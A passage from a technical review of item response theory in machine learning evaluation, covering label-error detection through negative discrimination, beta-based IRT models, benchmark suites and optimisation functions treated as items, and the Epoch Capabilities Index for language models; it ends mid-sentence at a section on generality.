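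### Twenty wrong labels among 200

Their 128 classifiers included decision trees, neural networks, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour rules and logistic regression. They tested each one by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and has the classifier label each part after training on the other nine. They then added seven artificial classifiers. One always gives the recorded label, one never does, one always gives the most common class, and one always gives the rarest. The other three pick labels at random in proportion to the class frequencies.

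Their main test problem was Cassini, a toy dataset with two features, three classes and 200 points, to which they added 10% random noise. They also used eight real datasets from a public repository and printed the results for one of them, the heart-disease data. They fitted a three-parameter model for each dataset.

On the Cassini dataset, discrimination (*a*) was negative for 20 points and positive for the other 180. The 20 were exactly the deliberately mislabelled points.

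A short argument shows why this works. Suppose two data points in a two-class problem have identical features but different labels. A fixed classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. If the chance of success on one is *P*(θ), the chance on the other is 1 − *P*(θ), and in the 2PL

$$1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{a(\theta-b)}}$$

Flipping a label therefore leaves the difficulty unchanged and reverses the sign of the discrimination. For example, mislabelling an easy point with *b* = −2 and *a* = 2 changes *a* to −2 and leaves *b* unchanged. With three classes this holds only approximately, because a classifier can predict a class that is neither the original label nor the flipped one.

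The same formula shows where the method fails. If strong classifiers tend to get a point wrong under its correct label, *a* is negative, and a labelling error makes it positive, so the mislabelled point looks correctly labelled. None of the 180 correctly labelled points in Cassini had a negative *a*, so the toy problem was an easy test.

### Why the always-right classifier was not the most able

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expected the always-right classifier to have the highest estimated ability and the always-wrong one the lowest. This was not the case for either classifier on the Cassini or heart data, and many real classifiers had a higher estimated ability than the always-right one.

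The cause is the weighting of successes by discrimination. In a 2PL, the estimated ability of a classifier that succeeds on every instance is the θ that solves

$$\sum_{a_i>0}a_i\big(1-P_i(\theta)\big)=\sum_{a_i<0}|a_i|\big(1-P_i(\theta)\big)$$

If no discrimination is negative, the right side is zero and the left side is always positive, so no finite ability is high enough to make them equal. Negative discriminations make the right side positive, and the estimate is the finite ability at which the two sides are equal.

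For example, with 180 sound instances with *a* = 2 and *b* = −1 and 20 mislabelled ones with *a* = −1.5 and *b* = −2, the always-right classifier gets an ability of 0.22. A classifier that solves 175 of the sound instances and none of the mislabelled ones gets 0.80, although its accuracy is 87.5%.

When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues removed the instances with negative discrimination and refitted the model, the two artificial classifiers moved to the top and bottom of the scale, and some real classifiers reached almost 100% accuracy. Removing instances that good classifiers misclassify will raise their accuracy whatever the reason for the errors, so the improvement is not evidence that the removed labels were wrong.

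They concluded that their original expectation was wrong. If some labels are wrong, a classifier that matches all of them has probably overfitted or had access to the labels, as the always-right classifier did. This is convincing for Cassini, where the wrong labels are known. It is less convincing for the heart data, where a classifier that succeeds on a negatively discriminating patient may have detected a disease that the others missed, and the model would still lower its estimated ability.

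### What became of guessing

The random classifiers can be used to check the guessing parameter *c*. The class proportions in Cassini are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so a classifier that guesses in those proportions should be right 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 36% of the time. The fitted values of *c* for individual instances varied far too widely to match this rate, but the model did reproduce it across the whole dataset. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues averaged the fitted probabilities of success at the random classifiers' abilities over all the instances, they got 0.35, 0.36 and 0.36.

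A floor near zero is compatible with random guessing because the floor describes a respondent of infinitely low ability, and random guessers rank above that. On one Cassini point with such a floor, their fitted chance of success was 0.5, which puts their ability at about −2.1. A classifier can do worse than chance, and the always-wrong classifier has an accuracy of zero regardless of the number of classes.

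Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, treat a high guessing parameter, *c*, as a sign that an instance is noisy or unpredictable. They fitted item parameters to four medical datasets using 100 models from ten families. They then sorted the instances by each parameter, trained new models on 70% of them and tested on the other 30%. On a liver-disease dataset, training on the instances with the lowest guessing values and testing on those with the highest gave a mean accuracy of 0.51. Training on the highest and testing on the lowest gave 0.50, while a split that balanced low, medium and high values gave about 0.71. They take the poor results as evidence that unpredictable instances harm training.

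But accuracy fell just as far when the high-guessing instances were in the test set, which suggests a mismatch between the training and test sets. The 0.71 is not impressive either, because about 71% of the patients belong to one class and every split preserved the class proportions, so assigning every patient to that class would do equally well. On the heart data, training on low guessing values and testing on high ones gave the best average recall (the share of true cases found), which is odd if high values mark unpredictable patients.

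### Classifier characteristic curves

Psychometricians also use a counterpart to the item characteristic curve that plots one person's success on items of different difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues adapted this plot as the classifier characteristic curve. To draw one for the heart data, they dropped the instances with negative discrimination, sorted the rest by difficulty and divided them into six bins of equal size. They then plotted the share of instances that the classifier got right in each bin against the bin's mean difficulty.

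All the learned classifiers did well in the two easiest bins. In the fifth bin, a neural network and a support vector machine were still right every time, while the accuracy of flexible discriminant analysis and one of the decision trees had fallen to 0.81. In the hardest bin, a random forest had the highest accuracy at 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the neural network and 0.78 for the support vector machine. The neural network's overall accuracy was 0.97, so nearly all its errors were in the hardest sixth of the data.

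A two-nearest-neighbour classifier had the most unusual curve. It was the best on instances of low and medium difficulty but the second worst on the hardest. Its overall accuracy of 0.93 implies a success rate of about 0.6 in the last bin if it made no mistakes elsewhere. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that difficulty may be related to Thornton's separability index, the share of points whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. A patient surrounded by patients of the other class is hard for many methods to classify, but especially for one that bases its predictions on the nearest neighbours.

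Splitting the results by difficulty is more useful than giving a single accuracy figure. If most future patients will be easy cases, the nearest-neighbour rule is a good choice, but someone who cares about the difficult ones would do better with another classifier. Still, six bins from 270 patients hold at most 45 patients each, so one patient changes a bin's result by at least 0.02. The order of the top three classifiers in the hardest bin depends on one or two patients. The nearest-neighbour rule's drop is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

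They also plotted the curves against discrimination, this time keeping the negative instances. The best classifiers on positively discriminating instances were generally the worst on negatively discriminating ones, which almost follows from the definition. More interestingly, they remarked that the support vector machine's errors seemed to be the best predictor of discrimination. If so, listing one good classifier's mistakes would find most of the suspicious instances without running 128 classifiers or fitting a model. The 2016 experiment did not compare how well the two methods detect labelling errors.

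### Predicted probabilities in place of right and wrong

A matrix of successes and failures doesn't show how confident each classifier was. In *β³-IRT*, Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019) instead filled each cell with the probability that the classifier gave to the instance's recorded class. Two classifiers that gave that class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.55 would both have scored 1 in a matrix of successes and failures.

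Their model puts ability θ and difficulty δ on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell's value comes from a beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters (θ/δ)<sup>*a*</sup> and ((1 − θ)/(1 − δ))<sup>*a*</sup>. The expected value is

$$E[p]=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right)^{-a}}$$

The expected response equals one half when θ = δ. For *a* above 1, the curve is S-shaped. For *a* between 0 and 1, it is steep near both ends and flatter in the middle, so the instance distinguishes among the weakest classifiers and among the strongest better than among average ones. At *a* = 1, the curve bends in only one direction, or is a straight line if δ = 0.5. Negative values of *a* give decreasing curves with the same kinds of shape. With δ = 0.5, a classifier with θ = 0.8 has an expected response of 0.94 if *a*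 = 2, 0.67 if *a* = 0.5 and 0.06 if *a* = −2.

Substituting θ′ = ln(θ/(1 − θ)) and *b* = ln(δ/(1 − δ)) turns Chen and colleagues' formula into the ordinary 2PL curve, so the expected values are no more flexible than before. Chen and colleagues present the variety of shapes as a major advantage over logistic models, but the new shapes appear because the model maps an unlimited ability scale onto the interval from 0 to 1. The model does differ from the 2PL in its beta distribution and bounded scale.

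They credit β³-IRT's richer curves for its predicting students' answers better than a logistic model with discriminations in each of 33 online courses. The curves cannot be the reason, because both formulas can produce the same predictions. The fitting procedure is a more likely reason. They drew β³-IRT's abilities and difficulties from distributions based on each student's and question's counts of right and wrong answers, but drew the logistic model's from a standard normal distribution. The logistic model was a weak baseline. When the task was to predict students' average performance, it did worse than a constant prediction of 0.5 in 26 of the 33 courses.

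Chen and colleagues tested nine learned classifiers and three artificial ones on two synthetic problems and a set of handwritten threes and fives. Of the artificial classifiers, one always gave a probability of 0.5, one always chose the positive class and one always chose the negative class. The researchers flipped 20% of the test labels at random. In a two-class problem, flipping a label changes a response of *p* to 1 − *p*, which reverses the sign of the discrimination *a*. Most of the instances with negative discrimination were mislabelled, and when no digit labels were flipped, no digit had negative discrimination. On the synthetic problems, points near the boundary between the classes had high difficulty and low discrimination, while points far from it had low difficulty and high discrimination.

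Detection generally worked only if the training set was almost free of errors. Classifiers trained on wrong labels learn some of the errors, which distorts their abilities and makes errors in the test set harder to find. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with a small clean training set and gradually adding instances that appear correctly labelled under the model. The Cassini experiment was an exception. Its training parts also contained noise, but the method still found every planted error, probably because the classes were easy to learn.

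The estimated abilities hardly changed as Chen and colleagues flipped more test labels, until half the labels were wrong. Beyond that point, it is no longer clear which end of the ability scale means higher ability.

Chen and colleagues also propose ability as a new measure of how well a classifier estimates probabilities, but their results on the digits cast doubt on this. AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, had an accuracy of 0.775, close to the 0.8 that a perfect classifier would reach with a fifth of the labels flipped. It also had the best log loss, a standard penalty for poor probability estimates. Yet its ability was 0.49, the lowest of the nine learned classifiers, while naive Bayes, with an accuracy of 0.64 and one of the worst log losses, had an ability of 0.74.

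AdaBoost gave cautious probabilities, averaging 0.56 for the recorded class, and ability correlated more strongly with that average (a rank correlation of 0.83) than with accuracy (0.33). Overconfidence can raise the average. If a label is correct with probability 0.8, a classifier that reports 0.8 has an expected average response of 0.68, while one that reports 1 has an expected average of 0.8. Chen and colleagues value ability because it penalises low probabilities less on difficult instances, but it also seems to reward overconfidence.

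A negative discrimination can also be an artefact of the fit. A high response is equally consistent with an ability above the difficulty and a positive discrimination *a*, or an ability below the difficulty and a negative *a*. In *β⁴-IRT*, Ferreira-Junior, Silva Filho and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 respondents and 1,000 items with known parameters, and a maximum-likelihood fit of β³-IRT gave 109 discriminations the wrong sign. Holding all discriminations at 1 for the first 1,000 steps reduced the number to 37. They eliminated the errors by setting each sign from the correlation between the item's responses and the respondents' average scores, then fitting only the size of *a*.

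Anyone using negative discriminations to find bad labels should therefore refit from several starting points or check that correlation. Finding the sign also takes little of the model, since a correlation with average scores was enough to get all 1,000 right.

### Noise in the inputs

In *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty*, Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues tested whether difficulty predicts which instances are sensitive to errors in the measurements, a different kind of noise from wrong labels. They estimated difficulties for three datasets with a one-parameter model, using up to 2,000 sets of predictions per dataset from the online repository OpenML. They fitted the model as recommended in *Item response theory in AI* (2019), the journal extension of the 2016 experiment, and cite the 2019 paper for the usual range of difficulties, about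 −3 to 3.

They then trained 18 classifiers, each representing a family of methods that behave alike, and added random noise to each numerical feature of the test instances. The noise had a standard deviation one fifth of the feature's own. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, to compare each classifier's predictions with and without the noise. They ignored the true labels because an instance may no longer belong to its original class after noise is added.

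Predictions changed most on the hardest instances when inputs were disturbed, as expected if those instances lie near class boundaries. This is some independent evidence for the difficulty estimates, because the fit used no information about disturbed inputs. It also supports the plain failure rate to the same extent, since the failure rate ranks instances in the same order as a one-parameter model when the response matrix is complete.

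For naive Bayes and two other methods, however, the amount of noise mattered more than the difficulty. On a dataset of handwritten digits, three methods based on trees or rules changed their answers more on easy instances than on medium ones. For one of them, the easiest bin had 479 instances of the digit 6 before noise was added, but the classifier predicted a 6 for only 256 instances afterwards. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues attribute the drop in kappa to the dominance of a single class in the easy bins. A classifier can be stable without being good, since one that ignored its inputs would agree perfectly with itself. A later journal article, *Unveiling the robustness of machine learning families* (2024), develops the approach into a taxonomy of methods by robustness and instance difficulty.

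### Whether to remove negatively discriminating instances

Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* that testers usually discard questions with negative discrimination. In classifier evaluation, whether to discard such instances depends on the purpose.

For ranking classifiers, removing instances with negative discrimination is often better than keeping them in a 2PL fit. A mislabelled instance does not belong in the ranking, and if the label is right, removal at least prevents a correct answer from lowering a classifier's estimated ability. But removal also favours the current leaders, because the responses of the strongest classifiers in the pool determine which instances are removed. A new method that handles unusual cases well would lose exactly the instances on which it is better. It would be fairer to choose the instances with a separate pool of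 classifiers, or to have someone check the labels first.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues are more doubtful about deleting instances from training data, and say the effect needs to be analysed for each technique. Deleting mislabelled instances should help most methods, but if correctly labelled exceptions are deleted too, such as patients with an uncommon form of a disease, a classifier can't learn them. The training data will also look cleaner than the cases the classifier will meet in use.

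Someone looking for wrong labels, or for cases in which good methods fail, should keep the instances with negative discrimination and examine them one by one. The estimated abilities matter less for this purpose, but a poor ranking of the classifiers also makes the signs of the discrimination estimates misleading.

### Natural errors

Random flips are convenient because the experimenter knows where they are, but they are equally likely to affect any instance. People who label data make more mistakes on ambiguous cases, which tend to lie near class boundaries, where Chen and colleagues found low discriminations. Flipping a label reverses the sign of the discrimination, so a point with *a* = 2 moves to −2, which is easy to notice, while one with *a* = 0.2 moves to −0.2, which a modest pool of classifiers can hardly distinguish from zero. Natural errors are therefore likely to be concentrated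 where the method is least able to detect them.

Systematic labelling errors are worse than random ones. If annotators consistently mislabel one type of case, good classifiers will learn the mistake from the training data and repeat it on the test data. The mislabelled cases will then have positive discrimination, and the few correctly labelled cases of that type will have negative discrimination.

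Natural data also contain other sources of negative discrimination. Nobody had planted errors in the heart dataset, yet it had instances with negative discrimination, usually in regions dominated by the other class. In *Explanation-by-Example Based on Item Response Theory*, Cardoso, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) found positive discrimination for 94% of test instances in a dataset of software defects, 87% in one of sonar signals, 85% in the heart data and 78% in a credit dataset. Some of the remaining 6% to 22% may be mislabelled. But 120 of the 139 classifiers were random forests that differed only in their number of trees, so a negative value may mean only that larger forests do worse on the instance than smaller ones.

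The proportion of flagged instances that are actually mislabelled also depends on how many errors were planted. Suppose a method catches 95% of wrong labels and also flags 5% of correct ones. If 20% of the labels are wrong, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 83% of the flagged instances are mislabelled. If only 1% are wrong, the figure is 16%, or about five correct labels flagged for every wrong one.

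## Studies that treat whole datasets and optimisation problems as the items

A wrong label can reverse the discrimination of a single data point, but it barely changes a classifier's accuracy on a dataset of 1,000 points, so individual labels matter less when whole datasets are the items. Researchers who use datasets or optimisation problems as items have to decide what to put in each cell of the response matrix, because results come in different forms. A classifier gets a score on a dataset, a solver takes a certain time, and a randomised search reaches its target in only some runs.

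### Turning scores and run times into responses

Accuracy is the obvious score for a classifier, but it is not comparable between datasets with different class balance. Suppose one two-class dataset is evenly split and another has 95% of its cases in one class. A naive classifier that always names the most common class has an accuracy of 0.50 on the balanced dataset and 0.95 on the unbalanced one. Suppose also that a good classifier reaches 0.99 on both. If the naive classifier has an ability of −1 and the good one an ability of 1, logistic curves through these accuracies give the balanced dataset *b* = −1 and *a* = 2.3, and the unbalanced one *b* = −4.6 and *a* = 0.83. The unbalanced dataset looks much easier, yet the good classifier avoids 98% of the naive classifier's errors on the balanced dataset and only 80% on the unbalanced one. One remedy is to rescale each accuracy *s* by the naive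 classifier's accuracy *s*<sub>0</sub>:

$$s'=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

Another option is to use a measure that class balance does not affect, such as AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Song and Flach (2021), in *Efficient and Robust Model Benchmarks with Item Response Theory and Adaptive Testing*, fitted separate models to six measures, including accuracy, AUC and log loss. Log loss has no upper limit, so they used an exponential to convert it to a scale from 0 to 1, where a loss of 0.69 becomes 0.5. They ran each of 72 classifiers (nine methods with eight settings each) ten times on each of 165 datasets, training on a new random half of the data each time.

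One of their two models keeps the logistic curve but replaces the coin toss between success and failure with normal noise on the log-odds of the score *r*:

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(a(\theta-b),\,s^2\big)$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the noise. The second model is the beta model from *β³-IRT*, which suggests in a footnote that an entire dataset could be an item. For most of the six measures, the two models predicted held-out scores about equally well.

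Run times need a transformation too. If a solver has a limit of 5,000 seconds and the response is one minus the fraction of the limit used, solving a problem in 5 seconds instead of 50 raises the response by only 0.009. Taking logarithms of the run time and the limit first increases the difference to 0.27. Either way, a run that hits the limit scores zero, however much longer it would have needed. The repository ASlib, which collects results from portfolios of solvers, contains many run times of this kind. Researchers can also sort results into ordered categories, such as "solved within a minute", "solved within an hour" and "unsolved". The R software in Oldfield, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues (2024), *An Item Response Theory-Based R Module for Algorithm Portfolio Analysis*, accepts either continuous scores or graded categories.

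### Classification datasets

*Decoding machine learning benchmarks* (Cardoso, Santos and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of a dataset repository, OpenML-CC18, a curated collection of 72 classification datasets. Its items were still single data points rather than whole datasets. The researchers fitted a separate three-parameter model to up to 500 test instances from each dataset, then described the dataset by its shares of difficult instances (*b* above 1) and highly discriminating instances (*a* above 0.75). Both thresholds came from a study of a school mathematics exam. Eleven datasets were too large to process, and the fit failed on another.

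Of the remaining 60 datasets, 49 had fewer than 27% difficult instances and only seven had more than half. In 31 of the 60, at least 80% of the instances were highly discriminating. The most difficult datasets were also the least discriminating, which Cardoso and colleagues took to mean that hard datasets are less suitable for telling classifiers apart.

Part of that inverse relation may come from the scale, because the model was fitted separately to each dataset and the unit of ability therefore differs between them. Suppose an instance has *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 1.5 when abilities have a standard deviation of 1. In a dataset where abilities have a standard deviation of 0.4, rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1 gives the same curve *b* = 1.25 and *a* = 0.6, which changes the instance from "discriminating and not difficult" to "difficult and not discriminating".

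The pool was also narrow, since most of the responses came from 120 neural networks that differed only in depth. Cardoso and colleagues then ranked 12 ordinary classifiers and seven artificial ones with Glicko-2, a rating system for chess players, treating each dataset as a round of a tournament. A standard neural network had the highest rating of the ordinary classifiers, at 1,719, compared with 1,627 for a random forest. Its lead may reflect the pool, because an instance had high discrimination if it separated good neural networks from bad ones. The top three classifiers did not differ significantly in a follow-up statistical test.

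Negative discrimination makes less obvious sense when the items are whole datasets. Song and Flach argue that it is unrealistic and constrain *a* to be at least zero. If a dataset contains little pattern to learn, all classifiers should do about equally badly, which makes *a* close to zero. Overfitting could make a strong classifier do worse than a weak one on a particular split, but this should average out over many random splits, and a classifier prone to overfitting would not have received a high ability estimate from the other datasets.

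Ruling out negative discrimination assumes that stronger classifiers tend to do better on every dataset. A small dataset with a straight boundary between its classes could favour logistic regression over flexible methods that win on most other datasets. Its true discrimination would then be negative, and the constraint would hide this. Cardoso and colleagues found some reversals, such as a dataset called jm1 on which the best classifiers received the worst scores. They suspect that many of its instances have negative discrimination. The constraint is hard to justify when the purpose is to find odd datasets, because it prevents such results from appearing.

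The largest study with datasets as items is *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity*, by Pereira, de Queiroz and colleagues (2025). They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of 509 classification datasets from the performance of 95 classifiers. They then trained a regression to predict both parameters from complexity measures, which are statistics computed from the data, so someone with a new dataset can estimate its parameters without refitting the item response model.

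Complexity measures typically include the share of points whose nearest neighbour has a different label and the error of a straight dividing line. Both are error rates of simple classifiers. If these measures predict difficulty well, they are useful, because running two simple classifiers takes much less computation than running 95. Their success would be less convincing as evidence that difficulty is a property of the dataset independent of the classifiers, because the regression predicts the results of many classifiers partly from the results of a few.

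Pereira and colleagues also propose two benchmarks of 30 datasets each, one chosen for diversity and the other for greater difficulty, to replace the common practice of picking datasets from repositories at random. The harder benchmark suits strong methods, which get nearly everything right on easy datasets. But difficulty alone does not make a dataset informative, because all methods do poorly on a very noisy dataset, so their results don't help rank them.

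Song and Flach's results favour the diverse benchmark. They predicted the accuracies of a gradient boosting classifier, a method absent from their pool, on all 165 datasets. The beta model's typical error was 0.101 when they assumed the classifier had average ability. It fell to 0.078 after they tested the classifier on one dataset, chosen to be as informative as possible, and was still 0.078 after 150. So even a very small benchmark may be enough to estimate a single overall ability. The remaining error comes from chance and from how this classifier differs from others of the same ability. Adding more hard datasets would do little to reveal those differences, but a varied set of 30 might show on which kinds of data they occur.

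### Optimisation functions and evaluation budgets

In black-box optimisation, an algorithm searches for the best input to a function using only the function's values at the inputs it tries. Many of these algorithms are randomised, so researchers run each one several times and count how many runs reach a target value within a fixed number of function evaluations.

*On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison*, by Mattos, Ruud and colleagues (2021), models the counts directly. If algorithm *j* makes *N* attempts on function *i*, its number of successes *y* follows a binomial distribution:

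$$y_{ji}\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(N_{ji},P_{ji})$$

Here *P* is the 2PL's probability of success on a single attempt, so with *N* = 1 the model is the ordinary 2PL. With 11 attempts and *P* = 0.7, the expected count is 7.7. Mattos and colleagues used a Bayesian fit, with normal priors of standard deviation 5 on ability and difficulty and a prior that keeps *a* positive. (Their paper prints *b* − θ instead of θ − *b* in the formula for the fitted model, which would make abler algorithms fail more often. The estimates follow the usual convention, since the only function with a negative difficulty in their first suite is a plain linear slope, about as easy as an optimisation problem can be.)

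They fitted the model to archived results from two suites.

| | BBOB | PBO |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 real numbers | 16 bits |
| Functions | 24 | 23 |
| Algorithms | 13 | 12 |
| Difficulty | Mostly between 0 and 5 | Mostly negative |
| Discrimination | Mostly near 1 | Mostly high, with wide intervals |
| Ability | Mostly negative or near 0; highest median 0.3 | Mostly positive; some between 5 and 7.5 |

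Most BBOB functions were too hard for the algorithms, and only seven of the 24 supplied most of the information about ability. Most PBO functions discriminated well, but at ability levels far below those of the algorithms, which solved them almost every time. Mattos and colleagues conclude that most functions in both suites are unsuitable for comparing state-of-the-art algorithms by success rate.

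The BBOB pool did not represent the state of the art. Three of its 13 algorithms were versions of random search, and nine were general-purpose methods from SciPy, a standard Python library. It had no version of CMA-ES, a strong and widely used method for functions of this kind. Mattos and colleagues checked whether the choice of algorithms mattered by adding results from 2009, when the archive had 30 algorithms, and report consistent findings. This makes the conclusion about BBOB more credible, at least for the budgets and target they used.

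The budget can change difficulty as much as the pool can. If each trial on a function has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the target, an algorithm succeeds 10% of the time with 100,000 trials and 99% of the time with 5 million, the maximum for five-dimensional BBOB functions. With *a* = 1, the larger budget lowers the function's difficulty by about 7 units, which is more than the range containing most BBOB difficulties. A looser target would have a similar effect. A difficulty from such a study therefore applies to a function at a particular budget and target.

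Difficulty also depends on the size of the problem. With 16 bits there are only 65,536 possible inputs, and an algorithm with that many trials could check them all, so it isn't surprising that the PBO functions were easy. Mattos and colleagues repeated the analysis with 625 bits, where exhaustive search is impossible. The functions became harder and the algorithms' abilities fell, but the functions were still far too easy for most algorithms.

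Even then, the suite is "too easy" only when judged by success counts. If two algorithms always reach the target but one needs 1,000 trials and the other 100,000, the suite separates them very well by speed. People who compare optimisers often care most about speed, and a common measure of it is expected running time. But this measure is infinite for an algorithm that never succeeds, so it is awkward for a suite as hard as BBOB. A reasonable compromise would be to use success counts for hard functions and running times for easy ones, though that requires a model that can combine the two.

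The difference in discrimination is less certain than the difference in difficulty. The two suites were fitted separately, and the priors allow the pool's abilities to spread over several units instead of fixing their standard deviation at 1. If the BBOB abilities had a standard deviation of 3, a discrimination of 1 would be equivalent to 3 on the usual scale, which is not low. Mattos and colleagues attribute the low values to the high difficulties, since algorithms give similar results on functions that are far too hard for them. But when every run fails, the data contain almost no information about *a*, and the estimate should stay near or above the prior's median of 3.4. Values near 1 suggest instead that some algorithms succeeded and that their success was only loosely related to general ability.

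Repeated runs also make the model's assumptions more important. Suppose two algorithms have equal ability, and the model gives each a 50% chance of solving a particular function. If each runs once and only one succeeds, the result is consistent with the model. If each runs 11 times and one always succeeds while the other always fails, the odds against that result under the model are about 2 million to one, so the function must suit one algorithm better than the other. More runs make this easier to detect, but analysts who don't check for it will get intervals that are too narrow, because the 22 runs come from only two algorithms.

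### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most prominent current use of whole benchmarks as items is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which compares language models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched it with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), describes its model as similar in spirit to item response theory. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

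$$\mu_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. This is the 2PL curve with an average score in place of a probability.

The formula is useful here because no language model has been tested on every benchmark. Suppose one model scores 80% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130, another scores 40% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, and both slopes are 0.1. The first model has an estimated capability of 144 and the second has 146. Averaging raw scores would rank them in the opposite order. The difficulties are estimated from models tested on both benchmarks, or from longer chains of overlapping results.

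In 2026, Epoch AI replaced its earlier fit with a Bayesian one to get better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The current version assumes that scores follow a beta distribution around the expected score μ, with standard deviation 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)) (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). The value of σ differs between benchmarks, and the noise shrinks as μ approaches 0 or 1. The priors on capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range, and the prior on the slope keeps it positive. A model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to be included.

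The fit fixes the zero and unit of its raw scale by making the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes multiply to 1. Two anchor models then set the published scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

$$\mathrm{ECI}_m=130+20\,\frac{C_m-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}}-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

The anchors have no uncertainty by construction, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's value can shift slightly even if its own scores have not changed, because Epoch AI refits everything together when new results arrive.

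Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 better, but it saturates sooner. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an index of 166, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. With those values, the formula gives expected scores of 98.7% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, too close to separate the two models well, but 84% and 91% on WeirdML.

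A benchmark can have a shallow slope even when each of its questions discriminates well. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark whose questions differ widely in difficulty is somewhat sensitive over a wide range of capability, while one with questions of equal difficulty is very sensitive over a narrow range. For example, if every question has *a* = 1.5 and the difficulties are spread evenly from −3 to 3, the curve for the average score is only as steep in the middle as that of a single question with *a* = 0.65. The same applies to the discrimination of a classification dataset, so a low value for a whole dataset should be interpreted differently from a low value for a single data point.

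A beta distribution cannot produce scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.001 or 0.999 before fitting. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 0.999 requires a capability 33 points above the difficulty, while 0.9999 requires 44 points. A model's other scores limit how much a perfect score can raise its estimated capability, but the increase still depends on an arbitrary cutoff. This matters most for the strongest models, which have the most scores near 100%.

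Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers may train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and that they may publish only their best results, which it tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Comparison with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time, gives the scale some support. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that horizon.

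A single number also hides differences between models. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra has an index of 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 is 2 points behind it overall but 3 points ahead on software engineering. Adding people to the pool makes the problem worse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* replaces the single capability with four because some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI models, and so have no consistent place on one difficulty scale.

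### Gaps in a test suite, and the causes of difficulty

Repository studies are most useful for finding gaps in a set of tests. Adding up the information from all the items at each ability level shows where the set measures precisely, and this range can be compared with the algorithms' estimated abilities. For PBO, the two ranges hardly overlap. A table of success rates would also show that the functions are too easy, but the model indicates how much harder new ones should be and which existing ones add almost no information. Mattos and colleagues suggest choosing each algorithm's next function based on its results so far.

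Difficulty estimates are much less help in explaining why a problem is hard. Only four PBO functions had more than half of their estimated probability above a difficulty of zero. The goal in one is to find a sequence with low autocorrelation, and in another to place queens on a chessboard so that none attack each other. The other two, numbers 7 and 14, are altered versions of very simple problems. In number 7, the underlying task is to set every bit to 1, but the function scrambles the bits in small blocks, so changing one bit can undo the progress made with others. The estimates alone do not show that scrambling was the obstacle in two of these functions and not in the others.

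For the scrambled functions, however, the suite contains the evidence, because it also includes the simple problems unaltered and with other changes, such as irrelevant bits. All of those other versions were probably below zero, so the scrambling is the likely cause. This inference depends on pairs of problems that differ in one known respect. A repository of datasets that people happened to upload rarely contains such pairs, and fitting a larger model to it does not make up for their absence.

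## Describing an algorithm by more than its ability: generality and the inverted mapping

The 2PL describes each problem instance by two numbers, difficulty and discrimination, but each algorithm only by its ability. Suppose 100 instances are sorted into ten groups of ten, from easiest to hardest. Algorithm A solves every instance in the five easiest groups and none in the others. Algorithm B solves five instances in every group. Both have an accuracy of 50%, and if all the instances have the same discrimination, both get the same estimated ability, even though A is the better choice for an easy instance.

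The model cannot represent this difference because it gives every algorithm a success curve of the same shape. On a plot of the chance of success against difficulty, the slope where that chance is one half depends on *a*, a property of the instances. The slope could equally be a property of the respondent. Lumsden proposed this for people in 1980, according to *Person Fit and Person Reliability*, but few psychometricians have tried to define an index of a person's slope. Researchers who study algorithms have tried to remove the model's limitation either by adding a measure called generality or by fitting the model with algorithms as the items.

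### Generality

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo define generality from the scatter of an agent's results among problems of similar difficulty. They sort the problems into bins by difficulty, calculate the variance of agent *j*'s results in each bin *h*, and take the inverse of the sum:

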